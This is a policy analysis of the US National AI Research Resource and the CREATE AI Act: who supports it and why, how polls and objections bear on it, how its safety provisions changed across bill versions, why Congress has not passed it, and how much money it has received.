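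Besides safety studies, Clark wanted American academics to work at the same scale as industry and the government to become better able to develop its own frontier systems. Someone who thinks such systems are dangerous could support the safety studies and oppose the other two goals. Anthropic sells frontier models, so its support for public research does not imply that it wants fewer of them built.

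Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that advocates for AI safeguards, also endorsed the bill, but its stated reasons are closer to Heinrich's than to Colson's. After the committee approved the bill in June 2026, ARI's president, Brad Carson, praised its effects on access, innovation and the workforce (MacKenzie, *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*). He did not discuss catastrophic risk in that statement. ARI also campaigns for testing and oversight of AI, but those campaigns don't show that it supports NAIRR for that reason.

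### Supporters who see AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want more public money for research on AI's risks, even though they reject the assumption that superintelligence is coming. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call this funding a no-regret policy. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, with many obstacles.

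They contrast funding with licences for AI developers. A licence restricts what people may do, so the government has to justify it to citizens who don't share its predictions about AI. They argue that governments should avoid restrictions that reasonable people could reject, because nobody can reliably calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Research funding doesn't impose such restrictions, and they consider it an area where compromise is healthy.

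However, they want different research from Colson. They think AI safety research focuses too much on what models could do in principle and too little on how criminals and other hostile users actually behave. They favour studies of real use and projects that bring together researchers with opposing views. Much of this work needs access to data and people more than GPUs, so their argument supports NAIRR only to the extent that NAIRR helps with it.

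Critics of corporate concentration can favour public research without expecting superintelligence. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, credited American technological leadership partly to federal research money and broad access. He was most concerned about cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two thirds of the market. Booker supports NAIRR because of a similar worry that a few companies will direct research. But critics also fear that building NAIRR on those companies' clouds would strengthen them.

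Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, wants publicly funded computing but opposes regulating how developers build models. In March 2025, the firm's head of AI policy proposed a National AI Competitiveness Institute to provide computing, data and evaluation tools (Perault, 2025, *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure*). Perault argued that small companies needed this help to compete with larger ones and with China. He also wrote that the government should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of burdening model development.

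Andreessen Horowitz's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) proposes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced GPUs under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead of NSF. If each chip were as fast as an H100, the cluster would have roughly six times the computing power of the NAIRR pilot's federally funded systems in January 2026. Students, academics, non-profits and start-ups would have affordable access. The firm's support is easy to explain, since its own investments would benefit. The proposal resembles NAIRR, but it isn't an endorsement of the CREATE AI Act.

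### What voters tell pollsters

No published poll appears to have asked voters about NAIRR. The closest is a June 2024 online survey in which Data for Progress (2024) asked 1,225 likely voters about four senators' plan to spend $32 billion a year on AI research and development. Three of the senators, Young, Heinrich and Rounds, also sponsor the CREATE AI Act. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about reviewing AI models before their release, the Star-Telegram reported.

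| Question | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support spending nearly $32 billion of "taxpayer money" on AI research and development | 34% | 38% | 31% | 30% | Data for Progress |
| Same question, after reading about AI companies' lobbying | 25% | 31% | 21% | 21% | Data for Progress |
| No funding until Congress requires safety guidelines and third-party testing | 73% | 71% | 74% | 74% | Data for Progress |
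| Support formal review of the most advanced models before wide release | 68% | 76% | 63% | 64% | Star-Telegram |

Most voters in every party opposed the $32 billion plan. Democrats were eight points more likely than Republicans to support it, but the gap between men and women was about twice as large. Support fell when people read that technology companies had spent $64 million on lobbying.

These results are weak evidence about NAIRR. The proposed spending was more than 70 times the average annual cost of the NAIRR Task Force's plan. In the question about safety laws, Data for Progress told respondents that other advocates objected to investing in "AI companies, like Amazon and Google" before such laws existed, but did not mention universities. Respondents could choose between waiting for the laws and funding research regardless, so people who opposed all such spending had to pick the first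 answer or neither. Data for Progress ran the survey with Accountable Tech, an advocacy group (Fairclough, *A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn't Fund AI Innovation*).

Voters are more supportive of university research when the question leaves out AI. AP-NORC's *Few support punitive funding cuts to colleges and universities* (2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,175 adults, with a margin of error of four percentage points. Six in ten wanted to maintain federal funding for scientific and medical research at colleges and universities, and the support was bipartisan. NAIRR is partly an AI subsidy and partly a university programme, so its popularity would probably depend on which part a pollster described.

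Polls show that voters of both parties also want rules for AI, though politicians may find it easier to agree on research funding. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called government action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. An older poll in TIME found large majorities in both parties sceptical of racing China to build more powerful AI without domestic rules.

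### Same measure, different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a similar kind of agreement in a 1995 article, "Incompletely Theorized Agreements". His main example was judges, who can agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow reason for it, without sharing a theory of justice. Citizens can likewise agree to protect an endangered species without settling whose reason is right. One may value nature for its own sake, another may want a stable ecosystem, and a third may hope the species will yield a medicine.

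Sunstein thought such agreements let people with deep disagreements live and act together, because nobody has to give up a basic belief. But he also thought that people who never discuss their deeper reasons may miss mistakes in those reasons and have little to guide them in new cases.

Almost all of NAIRR's backers accept a narrow reason for the programme, that capable researchers lack the equipment they need. Young, Booker and Colson can agree on this while disagreeing about whether the main danger is China, corporate power or AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise policymakers to choose measures that people with different values can accept.

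The comparison is weaker for what NAIRR's supporters have agreed to do. A law protecting a species settles the practical question, but a law creating NAIRR leaves open which researchers get compute and for what. Sunstein also discussed agreements in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as when they all condemn murder but disagree about abortion. NAIRR's supporters similarly agree that a shared resource should exist, but they have put off much of the argument about how to use it.

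### What could divide the supporters

None of these supporters has said publicly what would make them withdraw. The best evidence comes from 2025, when NSF stopped naming safety and climate among the pilot's priorities and added open-source tools. The coalition stayed together after the change, with Booker and Heinrich sponsoring the bill again and the AI Policy Network endorsing it. The pilot now has slightly more non-governmental partners than the 25 Clark counted in early 2024. But this was a mild test, because the sums were small.

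NAIRR would lose its broadest appeal if it focused mainly on safety. Indiana University and the trade associations support it because it would serve many fields, and Rounds mentioned health care as well as national security. A university whose AI researchers mostly work on farming or medicine would have less reason to lobby for a resource focused on safety. The administration might accept research on interpretability and control, which it already wants for military use. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object if safety meant only the study of dangerous capabilities. The AI Policy Network and the Center for AI Policy would have the most to gain.

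Aiming NAIRR at open models would please Andreessen Horowitz, the administration and the AI Alliance, an international group. The Alliance's *Statement on Establishing the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* backed the resource as a way to support responsible, open innovation. Clark wanted NAIRR to host existing open models so that academics could test them. People who fear loss of control would find it harder to accept training and releasing more powerful models, since no one can recall a model after others have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open release for now, but concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one ever existed.

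Using NAIRR to compete with China would affect the coalition differently depending on the method. Nearly everyone in it can accept competing through more trained students and better equipment. Restrictions on foreign researchers would put some supporters of the China argument in conflict with universities and with Andreessen Horowitz, which wants the country to attract foreign scientists. A race to build the most capable models would also be hard to reconcile with Colson's reason for supporting the bill, and I expect it would lose the support of safety groups before that of companies.

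### Objections to the spending

Few organisations have published a case against NAIRR, and the June 2026 committee vote was unanimous. Resistance to its cost is easier to find. When the pilot launched, Axios' *NSF launches AI research hub* (2024) reported that Congress was reluctant to approve new spending and that NSF was already short of money.

A sceptic can also argue that the programme is too small for its ambitions. Clark estimated that the H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would cost about $10.5 billion, four times the $2.6 billion the NAIRR Task Force proposed to spend over six years. That budget won't let the programme match the largest companies. Supporters can reasonably defend it as a way to let academics run experiments that four GPUs can't handle, but then they should not promise a public rival to frontier laboratories.

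The sponsors answered the cost objection by relying on donations and leaving the funding amount out of the bill. CRA, which represents computing researchers, whom the bill was meant to help, warned that if Congress required NAIRR but did not pay for it, NSF would have to take the money from its other work. Donations were unlikely to cover the shortfall. The association asked whether it was prudent to maintain the programme on those terms. A chemist or mathematician who relies on NSF grants could reasonably prefer no NAIRR to one that takes money from other research.

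The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, saw value in wider access and cooperation between agencies but questioned the programme's priorities and management. In its paper *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), it objected that the task force wanted diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility to guide every part of the resource. Officials might, it said, reject useful research because its results affected some groups more than others. It also warned that sharing authority among several committees could slow decisions, and that drawing money from many agencies' budgets could make funding unstable and let agencies with more money decide what researchers studied.

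The American Action Forum's first objection was about how officials might interpret the bill, since the bill itself did not prescribe the rules the group feared. That objection has mattered less since the change of administration, though a later administration could bring the earlier priorities back. The objection about funding has remained more relevant. CRA, which wants public AI research to succeed, raised much the same concern two years later.

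### Does funding take the place of rules?

Some advocates object that agreeing to fund research lets Congress look active on AI without placing duties on the companies that build it. Few people oppose paying for computers, whereas rules on testing or liability impose costs on organised and wealthy opponents. Accountable Tech and Data for Progress put this case to voters in a poll that asked whether safety laws should come before funding.

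Some of NAIRR's supporters also back efforts to limit AI regulation, which lends the objection some weight. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, has proposed a light-touch AI framework and the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers apply for waivers from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes ITI and TechNet, which endorsed the CREATE AI Act, and Microsoft and Meta, which contribute to the NAIRR pilot. A company can sincerely believe that research is beneficial and regulation is harmful, but its support for NAIRR is not evidence that it would accept binding rules.

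Some of these organisations also asked for government testing of AI. In 2024, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The Software and Information Industry Association, which also backs Cruz's framework, signed a letter that paired the CREATE AI Act with a bill to strengthen NIST's role in AI. It said NAIRR would give researchers the computing power to analyse models and assess their risks.

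The House Science Committee again took up NAIRR and AI risk together on 25 June 2026, when it considered ten AI bills in one session. They included the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, and a bill to have NIST build a database of AI flaws like the one it runs for cybersecurity. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, described the bills in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026). Obernolte introduced or co-introduced three of them: the CREATE AI Act, the CAISI bill, and one on how developers document their models. This is good evidence that work on NAIRR has not stopped legislators from working on AI risk.

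It is weaker evidence that they are willing to regulate. Most of the bills, as Lofgren described them, give work to NIST or NSF. NIST would write guidance on documenting models and maintain the flaw database, while developers would face few new duties. One reason is that the committee oversees science agencies, so it writes bills about them. A critic who wants mandatory testing could still say that Congress had avoided the question in all ten bills.

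The same people have found it harder to agree on binding rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was revising the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with Obernolte. Her new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. It would override only state laws that were less strict. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Beyer, Obernolte's partner on NAIRR, had become a co-chair of a new cross-party caucus on AI safety and innovation.

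Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, so the next Congress may have to decide on rules that NAIRR's sponsors do not all support. After three versions of the bill, Congress has yet to give NAIRR a permanent legal basis. The argument that funding has displaced those rules assumes that Congress has done this and can point to it as an achievement.

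## What would the CREATE AI Act do, and why is it not law?

The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR a permanent programme under NSF and set in law who may use it and what it must offer. The sponsors have rewritten the bill heavily since 2023, and most of its safety rules were gone by 2026. Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024, and a House committee approved a new version in June 2026, but neither the full House nor the full Senate appears to have voted on it.

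### Three versions of the text

The 2023 bill is the first version that Senators Heinrich, Young, Booker and Rounds introduced. In April 2026 they introduced a much shorter one, S. 4441, cited here as the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026). The House has its own bill, H.R. 2385, and its science committee replaced the whole text in June 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), called the House substitute below, is a draft of the new text from three days before the vote.

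| | 2023 bill | 2026 Senate bill | 2026 House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must create NAIRR | Within a year | Within a year | Only if its director finds the pilot successful, with no deadline |
| Purposes | Safe, reliable and trustworthy AI research; wider access; research capacity; testing of AI systems | Research; workforce skills | Research; workforce skills; research capacity |
| Oversight | NSF office, steering group of agencies, advisory committees | NSF office, one advisory committee | NSF director, with an existing interagency committee |
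| Resources | Computing, data, training, structured access to models, testbeds arranged with NIST | Computing, data, software, models, testbeds, training | Computing, data, software, models, testbeds, training |
| Main users | Universities, non-profits, federal bodies, small firms with federal funding | Universities, non-profits, federal bodies including Congress and the courts, small firms with federal funding | Universities, non-profits, federal bodies, small firms with federal funding |
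| Fees | Optional, with a free tier | Optional, with a free tier | Optional, with a free tier |
| Research security | 2021 presidential memorandum | 2021 presidential memorandum | Existing laws on foreign influence and disclosure of funding |
| Mentions of safety or trustworthiness | Purpose, training, review of applications, audits, priority for compute | None | Training, review of resources |
| Sum authorized | None | None | None |

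### What happened to the safety rules

The 2023 bill repeatedly addressed safety. One of its four purposes was to advance "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research, and another was to support the testing of AI systems developed and deployed in the United States. NAIRR's operator would have reviewed applications, and audited research that used the resource, for problems with privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety and security. New users would have taken training on most of the same subjects. Staff, researchers and the public would have been able to anonymously report breaches of the programme's scientific integrity guidance.

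The 2023 bill also required the operator to give "a significant percentage" of each year's compute to projects focused mainly on these subjects, and to give them priority when demand exceeded supply. This was a weak guarantee, because the bill set no figure and the list of qualifying subjects ended with any other topic that showed a project to be in the public interest. A study of crop disease might have qualified as easily as a study of deceptive AI models, so an operator could have met the requirement without supporting any AI safety research. Still, a safety researcher could have cited the clause in an application, and Congress could have asked NSF how much compute such projects received.

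The 2026 Senate bill doesn't contain the words "safety" or "trustworthy", or any rules on ethics or privacy. Some supporters still describe it in the older terms. Heinrich's office lists testing and evaluation among the bill's goals, and TechNet's president, in endorsements from the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026), said it would help people build "safe and trustworthy AI". Wider access to compute may well do that, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to use the compute for that purpose.

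The House substitute keeps two of the safety provisions. NAIRR's operator would train new users on the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems, and NSF would review NAIRR's resources for safety concerns. The House committee strengthened the review clause, which covered only ethics, privacy and civil rights in the 2023 bill. However, the draft requires NSF to carry out the review under section 5603, which covers eligibility, open-source software, fees and research security but has no safety rules. The reference may be left over from an earlier draft.

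NSF could examine a dataset or model before offering it to researchers and still know little about how they planned to use it. Neither 2026 text requires or forbids a safety review of proposed projects, so NSF could add one to the application process without a new law.

The House committee addressed safety in other bills on the same day. According to records from House Science Committee Republicans, members added research on explainability and interpretability to the bill that would establish CAISI in law. They also directed CAISI to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously, and added support for independent testing to a bill on training the AI workforce. Congress could reasonably assign safety work to CAISI and have NAIRR supply computing power, but outside safety researchers need computing power too, and none of these amendments reserves any for them. Congress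 could also pass the NAIRR bill without passing the CAISI bill.

### Who would run NAIRR

Under the House substitute, NSF would have to create NAIRR only if its director determined that the pilot was successful. The draft doesn't define success or say when the director must decide. The House bill had no such condition when Obernolte and Beyer introduced it in 2025, according to The Lobby News' summary, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), which says NSF "must" establish the programme. The committee's Republicans understated the substitute's effect when they described it as making "conforming and technical changes".

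The condition might make little difference while NSF wants the programme. The agency ran the pilot, has published favourable figures on its use, and chose an organisation to run the permanent version in September 2026, so its director would find it awkward to call the pilot a failure now. But a director under orders to cut spending could withhold the finding indefinitely. The Senate bill sets a one-year deadline, so it would better protect NAIRR from a hostile administration.

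Both 2026 texts have a simpler management structure than the 2023 bill, which closely followed the NAIRR Task Force's plan. Under the 2023 bill, a steering group of agency officials, chaired by the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, would have approved the operating plan, requested the budget and chosen performance measures. NSF would have set up an office with at least three full-time staff, picked an outside operator and assessed the operator's performance every year. Advisory committees would have included members from companies, universities and public interest groups.

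The Senate bill keeps the NSF office but drops the steering group. The House substitute leaves most decisions to the NSF director, who "may" choose an outside operator by competition. It doesn't say whether the San Diego centre, which won such a competition in 2026, would have to compete again.

Fewer committees should mean faster decisions but less outside checking, because the 2023 bill also required an independent evaluator and neither 2026 text does. The Senate bill would have NSF publish an annual report on NAIRR's progress, while the House substitute would have the operator review the programme's performance itself. The House substitute also limits the staff it covers to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents, which could be a problem for a university operator that employs foreign engineers on temporary visas.

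### Access to models and testbeds

The 2023 bill required NAIRR to offer structured access to AI models, which lets researchers use a model through a controlled interface without possessing its parameters. It also required NAIRR to work with NIST on access to testbeds, which are controlled settings for measuring and comparing AI systems, and to publish a catalogue of open testbeds. Both duties depended on Congress providing the money.

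The 2026 Senate bill lists "models" and "testbeds" among the resources that NAIRR must offer, but it does not mention a structured-access interface or NIST. Its text therefore does not support FedScoop's report that the bill would provide structured access and testbeds developed with NIST. The House substitute has a similar list and would have NIST support NAIRR "as practicable and appropriate", but it does not assign NIST any testbeds.

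The change makes only a limited difference to researchers who want to test closed commercial models. No version would have forced a company to open its models to them, so NSF would have needed the company's agreement even under the 2023 bill. But that bill would have given NSF a standing duty to seek access and build the interface. Under the 2026 texts, which refer to "models," NSF could comply by offering only open-weight ones.

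### Users, fees and foreign influence

All three texts limit use of NAIRR to people in the United States who belong to an eligible organisation. A non-profit that tests AI models would qualify, but a commercial auditor would have to be a small business with federal funding or get special permission. The Senate bill adds Congress and the courts to the eligible bodies. The House substitute instead lets the operator share resources with Congress to educate its members and staff about AI.

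The rules on foreign ties differ more. The 2023 and Senate bills exclude anyone who works for or acts on behalf of the government of a listed foreign country, such as China or Russia. Under the House substitute, an eligible organisation "may not operate within a foreign country of concern". Read literally, this could affect American universities with campuses in China, such as New York University, even for research they do at home. A university might argue that its foreign campus is a separate legal entity, but the draft doesn't settle the point.

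The research security rules concern foreign influence and are not designed to stop an eligible American researcher from building something dangerous. Under the 2023 and Senate bills, NSF would follow a January 2021 presidential memorandum on protecting federally funded research, and NAIRR would have a named official responsible for compliance. The House substitute relies on research security provisions that Congress has already passed.

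Each version of the bill lets NSF charge for access, as long as it keeps a free tier and NAIRR's main purpose remains research. Both 2026 texts let the programme keep the fees, and the Senate bill lets it spend them without waiting for an appropriation. The size of the free tier would depend on available funding, so no version guarantees researchers a fixed amount of compute.

The Senate bill would require NSF to encourage users to make the software they develop with NAIRR open-source, whereas the House substitute encourages this only for software that NSF and the operator develop to run the programme. The Senate bill doesn't specify whether "software" includes the trained parameters of an AI model. If the term does include them, NSF would be encouraging researchers to release open-weight models.

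### Votes in two Congresses

Heinrich and his three co-sponsors introduced the first Senate version on 27 July 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 31 July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved the House version by voice vote on 11 September, according to GovInfo (2023), the government's online document archive.

The bill specified no funding when it was introduced, but the House committee added an amount in 2024. DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, reported that Lofgren's amendment authorized $430 million a year from 2025 to 2030, or nearly $2.6 billion in total, about what the task force had requested. CRA's *House Science Committee Passes Nine Bills* (2024) described the bill as perhaps the most important for computing researchers of the nine AI bills the committee passed that day.

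When a committee reports a bill, it only recommends it to the full chamber, whose leaders decide whether to schedule a vote. The Senate committee reported its bill on 17 December 2024, less than three weeks before that Congress ended. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists the committee's approval as the last action. Both bills lapsed in January 2025.

Obernolte and Beyer introduced H.R. 2385 on 26 March 2025. Fifteen months later, on 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0, after accepting Obernolte's substitute and one amendment by voice vote. The amendment, from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, requires NAIRR's resources to be interoperable, so that researchers can use them together. The committee Democrats' record, *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, lists both changes.

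Some press accounts describe these events differently. FedScoop placed the Senate committee's approval in 2025 instead of 2024. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven bills cleared the House committee in July 2026, but the committee's records show that ten cleared on 25 June.

The new Senate bill has made less progress. The American Institute of Physics entry *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction on 29 April. Even if the House passed its version, the two chambers would have to agree on one text and settle whether NAIRR depends on the pilot's success.

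### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, teaching, workforce training and safety rules for the largest AI models. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal programmes into law. A larger bill of this kind offered NAIRR's supporters a way to get a vote, which their own bill had never received.

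It also brought NAIRR into a dispute over state AI laws. The draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said it would apply to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and to parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

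As a single bill, the draft might have needed to go through eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The research and education bills went to the House Science Committee. They introduced the safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He suggested the House could recombine them for a vote in December. He also hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, when members returned from the election campaign.

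No House vote on the NAIRR bill appears to have been reported by the start of December. The annual defence bill was another possible route, but according to Lau and colleagues, November's effort to add AI provisions to it centred on chip exports, after a scandal involving NVIDIA's chief executive. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. NAIRR could still get into a year-end bill, but it would have to compete with chip exports, which had much more political attention.

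### Why the bill has not passed

Congress had little time to pass the CREATE AI Act. In 2024, the House committee approved it in the same month that members left to campaign. MacKenzie's *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee* noted the same timing for a later group of AI bills. In September 2026, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

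Lack of time only partly explains why the bill is not law. The House can pass an uncontroversial bill after 40 minutes of debate if two thirds of those voting agree, and the Senate can pass one in moments if no senator objects. A bill with a 29–0 committee vote looks suitable for both. House leaders could have tried during several weeks in July and September 2026, so they probably had other priorities.

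The House bill's mostly Democratic sponsorship may be part of the reason it is not law, since Republicans set the chamber's schedule. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) lists 26 Democrats and nine Republicans as sponsors. The unanimous committee vote suggests that few Republicans oppose the bill, but Republican leaders may have heard little demand for it from their own members.

The theory that NAIRR needs to be part of a larger bill to pass has a good precedent. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of that year's defence bill. That act commissioned the plan for NAIRR and is the law the CREATE AI Act would amend. Congressional leaders have little reason to spend time on a small research programme by itself, but members will accept it in a package they already want to pass. The drawback is that NAIRR then depends on the rest of the package.

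Any broad AI bill in 2026 was likely to get caught up in the dispute over state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard.

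The FRONTIER Act is narrower than those proposals. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) called the wording the centre of the dispute. If leaders insisted on combining all the bills, NAIRR would have to wait for agreement on this clause.

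But neither 2026 version of the CREATE AI Act overrides state AI laws, and splitting the Great American AI Act meant Congress could pass the CREATE AI Act on its own. The dispute can't explain why the 2024 version failed, because that happened before the Senate voted on the ten-year ban. It could plausibly explain a delay only in 2026, and only if leaders preferred to pass a package.

Reluctance to authorize spending better explains what is missing from the text. At the June 2026 session, Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise the amount authorized for CAISI to $100 million, and Lofgren withdrew one that would have authorized appropriations for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) described lawmakers as looking to authorize money for the office. Members voted down a proposal for up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools.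 A NAIRR bill with a $2.6 billion price might have lost its unanimous support at that session.

The bill stalled in 2024 with $2.6 billion in it and had stalled again by September 2026 with no sum specified, so cost cannot be the only obstacle. Leaving out the money may have made a vote less likely, because universities would lobby harder for a law that promised them computers than for one that mainly confirmed an existing programme.

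The pilot also made passing the bill much less urgent. ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* noted that NSF launched the pilot after an executive order. NSF has kept it running without a law, so delaying the bill doesn't cut off researchers' access. This explanation is more convincing than the dispute over state laws because it fits both 2024 and 2026. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because no congressional leader has publicly given this reason for the delay.

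The pilot's survival is a better explanation for the bill's delay than a reason not to pass it. NSF can run NAIRR under its general powers, but a later administration could use the same powers to close it. The Senate bill would make that harder by requiring the programme to exist. Both the Senate bill and the House substitute would give other agencies a clearer basis for contributing, and the substitute expressly authorizes them to provide resources or money.

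Unless Congress acts first, both bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lofgren's 2024 amendment suggests that a Democratic majority on the science committee would be more willing to include a funding amount. It may also restore some of the safety language, although two Democrats helped write the Senate bill that omits it.

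The bill would still face obstacles under a Democratic majority. President Trump would have to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their authority over the subject. Senate Democrats have again chosen Chuck Schumer as their leader. He helped write the plan to spend $32 billion a year on AI research, which suggests he would support NAIRR, but he also controlled the Senate's schedule in December 2024, when the bill reached the calendar and expired without a vote.

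## How much public money has the agreement produced?

Congress appropriated $30 million for NAIRR in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), about 7% of the average yearly funding in the NAIRR Task Force's plan. NSF's main research account did not grow that year, so the money probably came out of funding for other science.

### Targets, requests and appropriations

The task force's $2.6 billion over six years averages about $433 million a year. In May 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group on AI (Schumer, Young, Heinrich and Rounds) called for a much larger sum, at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and wanted to reach it as soon as possible, but set no date. The target covers every civilian agency, so NAIRR would have been a small part of it.

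Each year the president requests funding for every agency, and Congress decides how much to provide. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists the amounts requested and provided for the agency back to 2008. The latest congressional figure for 2027 comes from the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science. The 2026 figure for NAIRR comes from a University of Colorado summary of that year's final bill.

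| Fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for NAIRR, yearly average | $433 million | $433 million | $433 million | $433 million | NAIRR Task Force |
| Target for all civilian AI spending | – | $32 billion | $32 billion | $32 billion | Senate working group |
| President's request for NSF | $11.35 billion | $10.18 billion | $3.90 billion | $3.96 billion | NSF |
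| Appropriation for NSF | $9.06 billion | $8.83 billion | $8.75 billion | Not final in May 2026; House committee proposed $7.0 billion | NSF, COSSA |
| President's request for NAIRR | Not shown separately | Not shown separately | Continues the pilot, no sum | Moves beyond the pilot, no sum | NSF |
| Appropriation for NAIRR | Not shown separately | Not shown separately | $30 million | No sum in the analysis of the House bill | University of Colorado, COSSA |

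Some published totals for NSF in 2025 are $234 million higher than the one in the table because they include construction money that was later cancelled. Congress had labelled the money as emergency spending, and President Trump cancelled it after deciding there was no emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2027 request leaves out a separate $900 million for an Antarctic research ship.

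NSF's historical figures cover whole accounts, so they don't show what NAIRR received in 2024 and 2025. The nearest figure is UIDP's estimate that NSF had invested $30 million in the pilot by mid-2025. Adding the 2026 appropriation gives about $60 million over three fiscal years. At the average rate in the task force's plan, three years of funding would have been $1.3 billion. The comparison is rough, because the task force expected spending to vary from year to year and UIDP probably left out the supercomputers that NSF was already paying for.

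Both parties' appropriators agreed to fund the programme. In July 2025 the Senate committee proposed $30 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The House committee proposed $25 million, according to the council's *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). Both figures were about $400 million below the task force's plan. The final law, which Congress completed in January 2026, used the higher one.

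Funding fell even further short of the $32 billion target. If NSF had spent its entire 2026 budget on AI, including the money for telescopes, polar stations and chemistry, it would have met only 27% of the target. Other agencies also fund AI research, but no plausible total for the civilian agencies comes close to $32 billion.

Including a sum in the CREATE AI Act might not have changed this. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026, and Congress appropriated 49% of that amount, down from 58% in 2024. At the 2026 rate, the $430 million a year in Lofgren's amendment would still have given NAIRR around $200 million, several times what it got. An authorized sum gives supporters a figure to argue for, but the appropriations committees can ignore it.

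### What the administration asked for

The administration's budget requests are hard to reconcile with its support for NAIRR. NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in 2025 and requested $655 million for 2027, a 32% cut. It also requested a 63% cut to the directorate that funds most academic computer science and is responsible for NAIRR. The 2027 request lists NAIRR among that directorate's key investments, but the directorate would have $346 million for all its work, less than the task force wanted for NAIRR alone.

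AI would still have fared better than most subjects under the request, which cut NSF's regular budget by 55%. NSF expected to make 2,100 new research grants in 2027 under this budget, down from 5,800 in 2025, and to fund 7% of research proposals, down from 18%. A researcher might then get time on a NAIRR supercomputer but have no grant to pay a student to use it.

The AI totals are imprecise. NSF warns that they may overlap with its spending on other topics, so a grant for an AI-designed material could be counted twice. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the 2026 request, gives a planned figure of $636 million for 2024. AI spending would therefore have risen by 52% in a year when the agency's total fell, and some of the rise may come from a change in what NSF counted. The 2026 and 2027 requests give the same AI total, $655.23 million, which suggests that the administration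 chose a sum to protect instead of adding up the cost of projects. A page on NSF's website, now titled *Super Intelligence*, gives a different figure of over $700 million a year.

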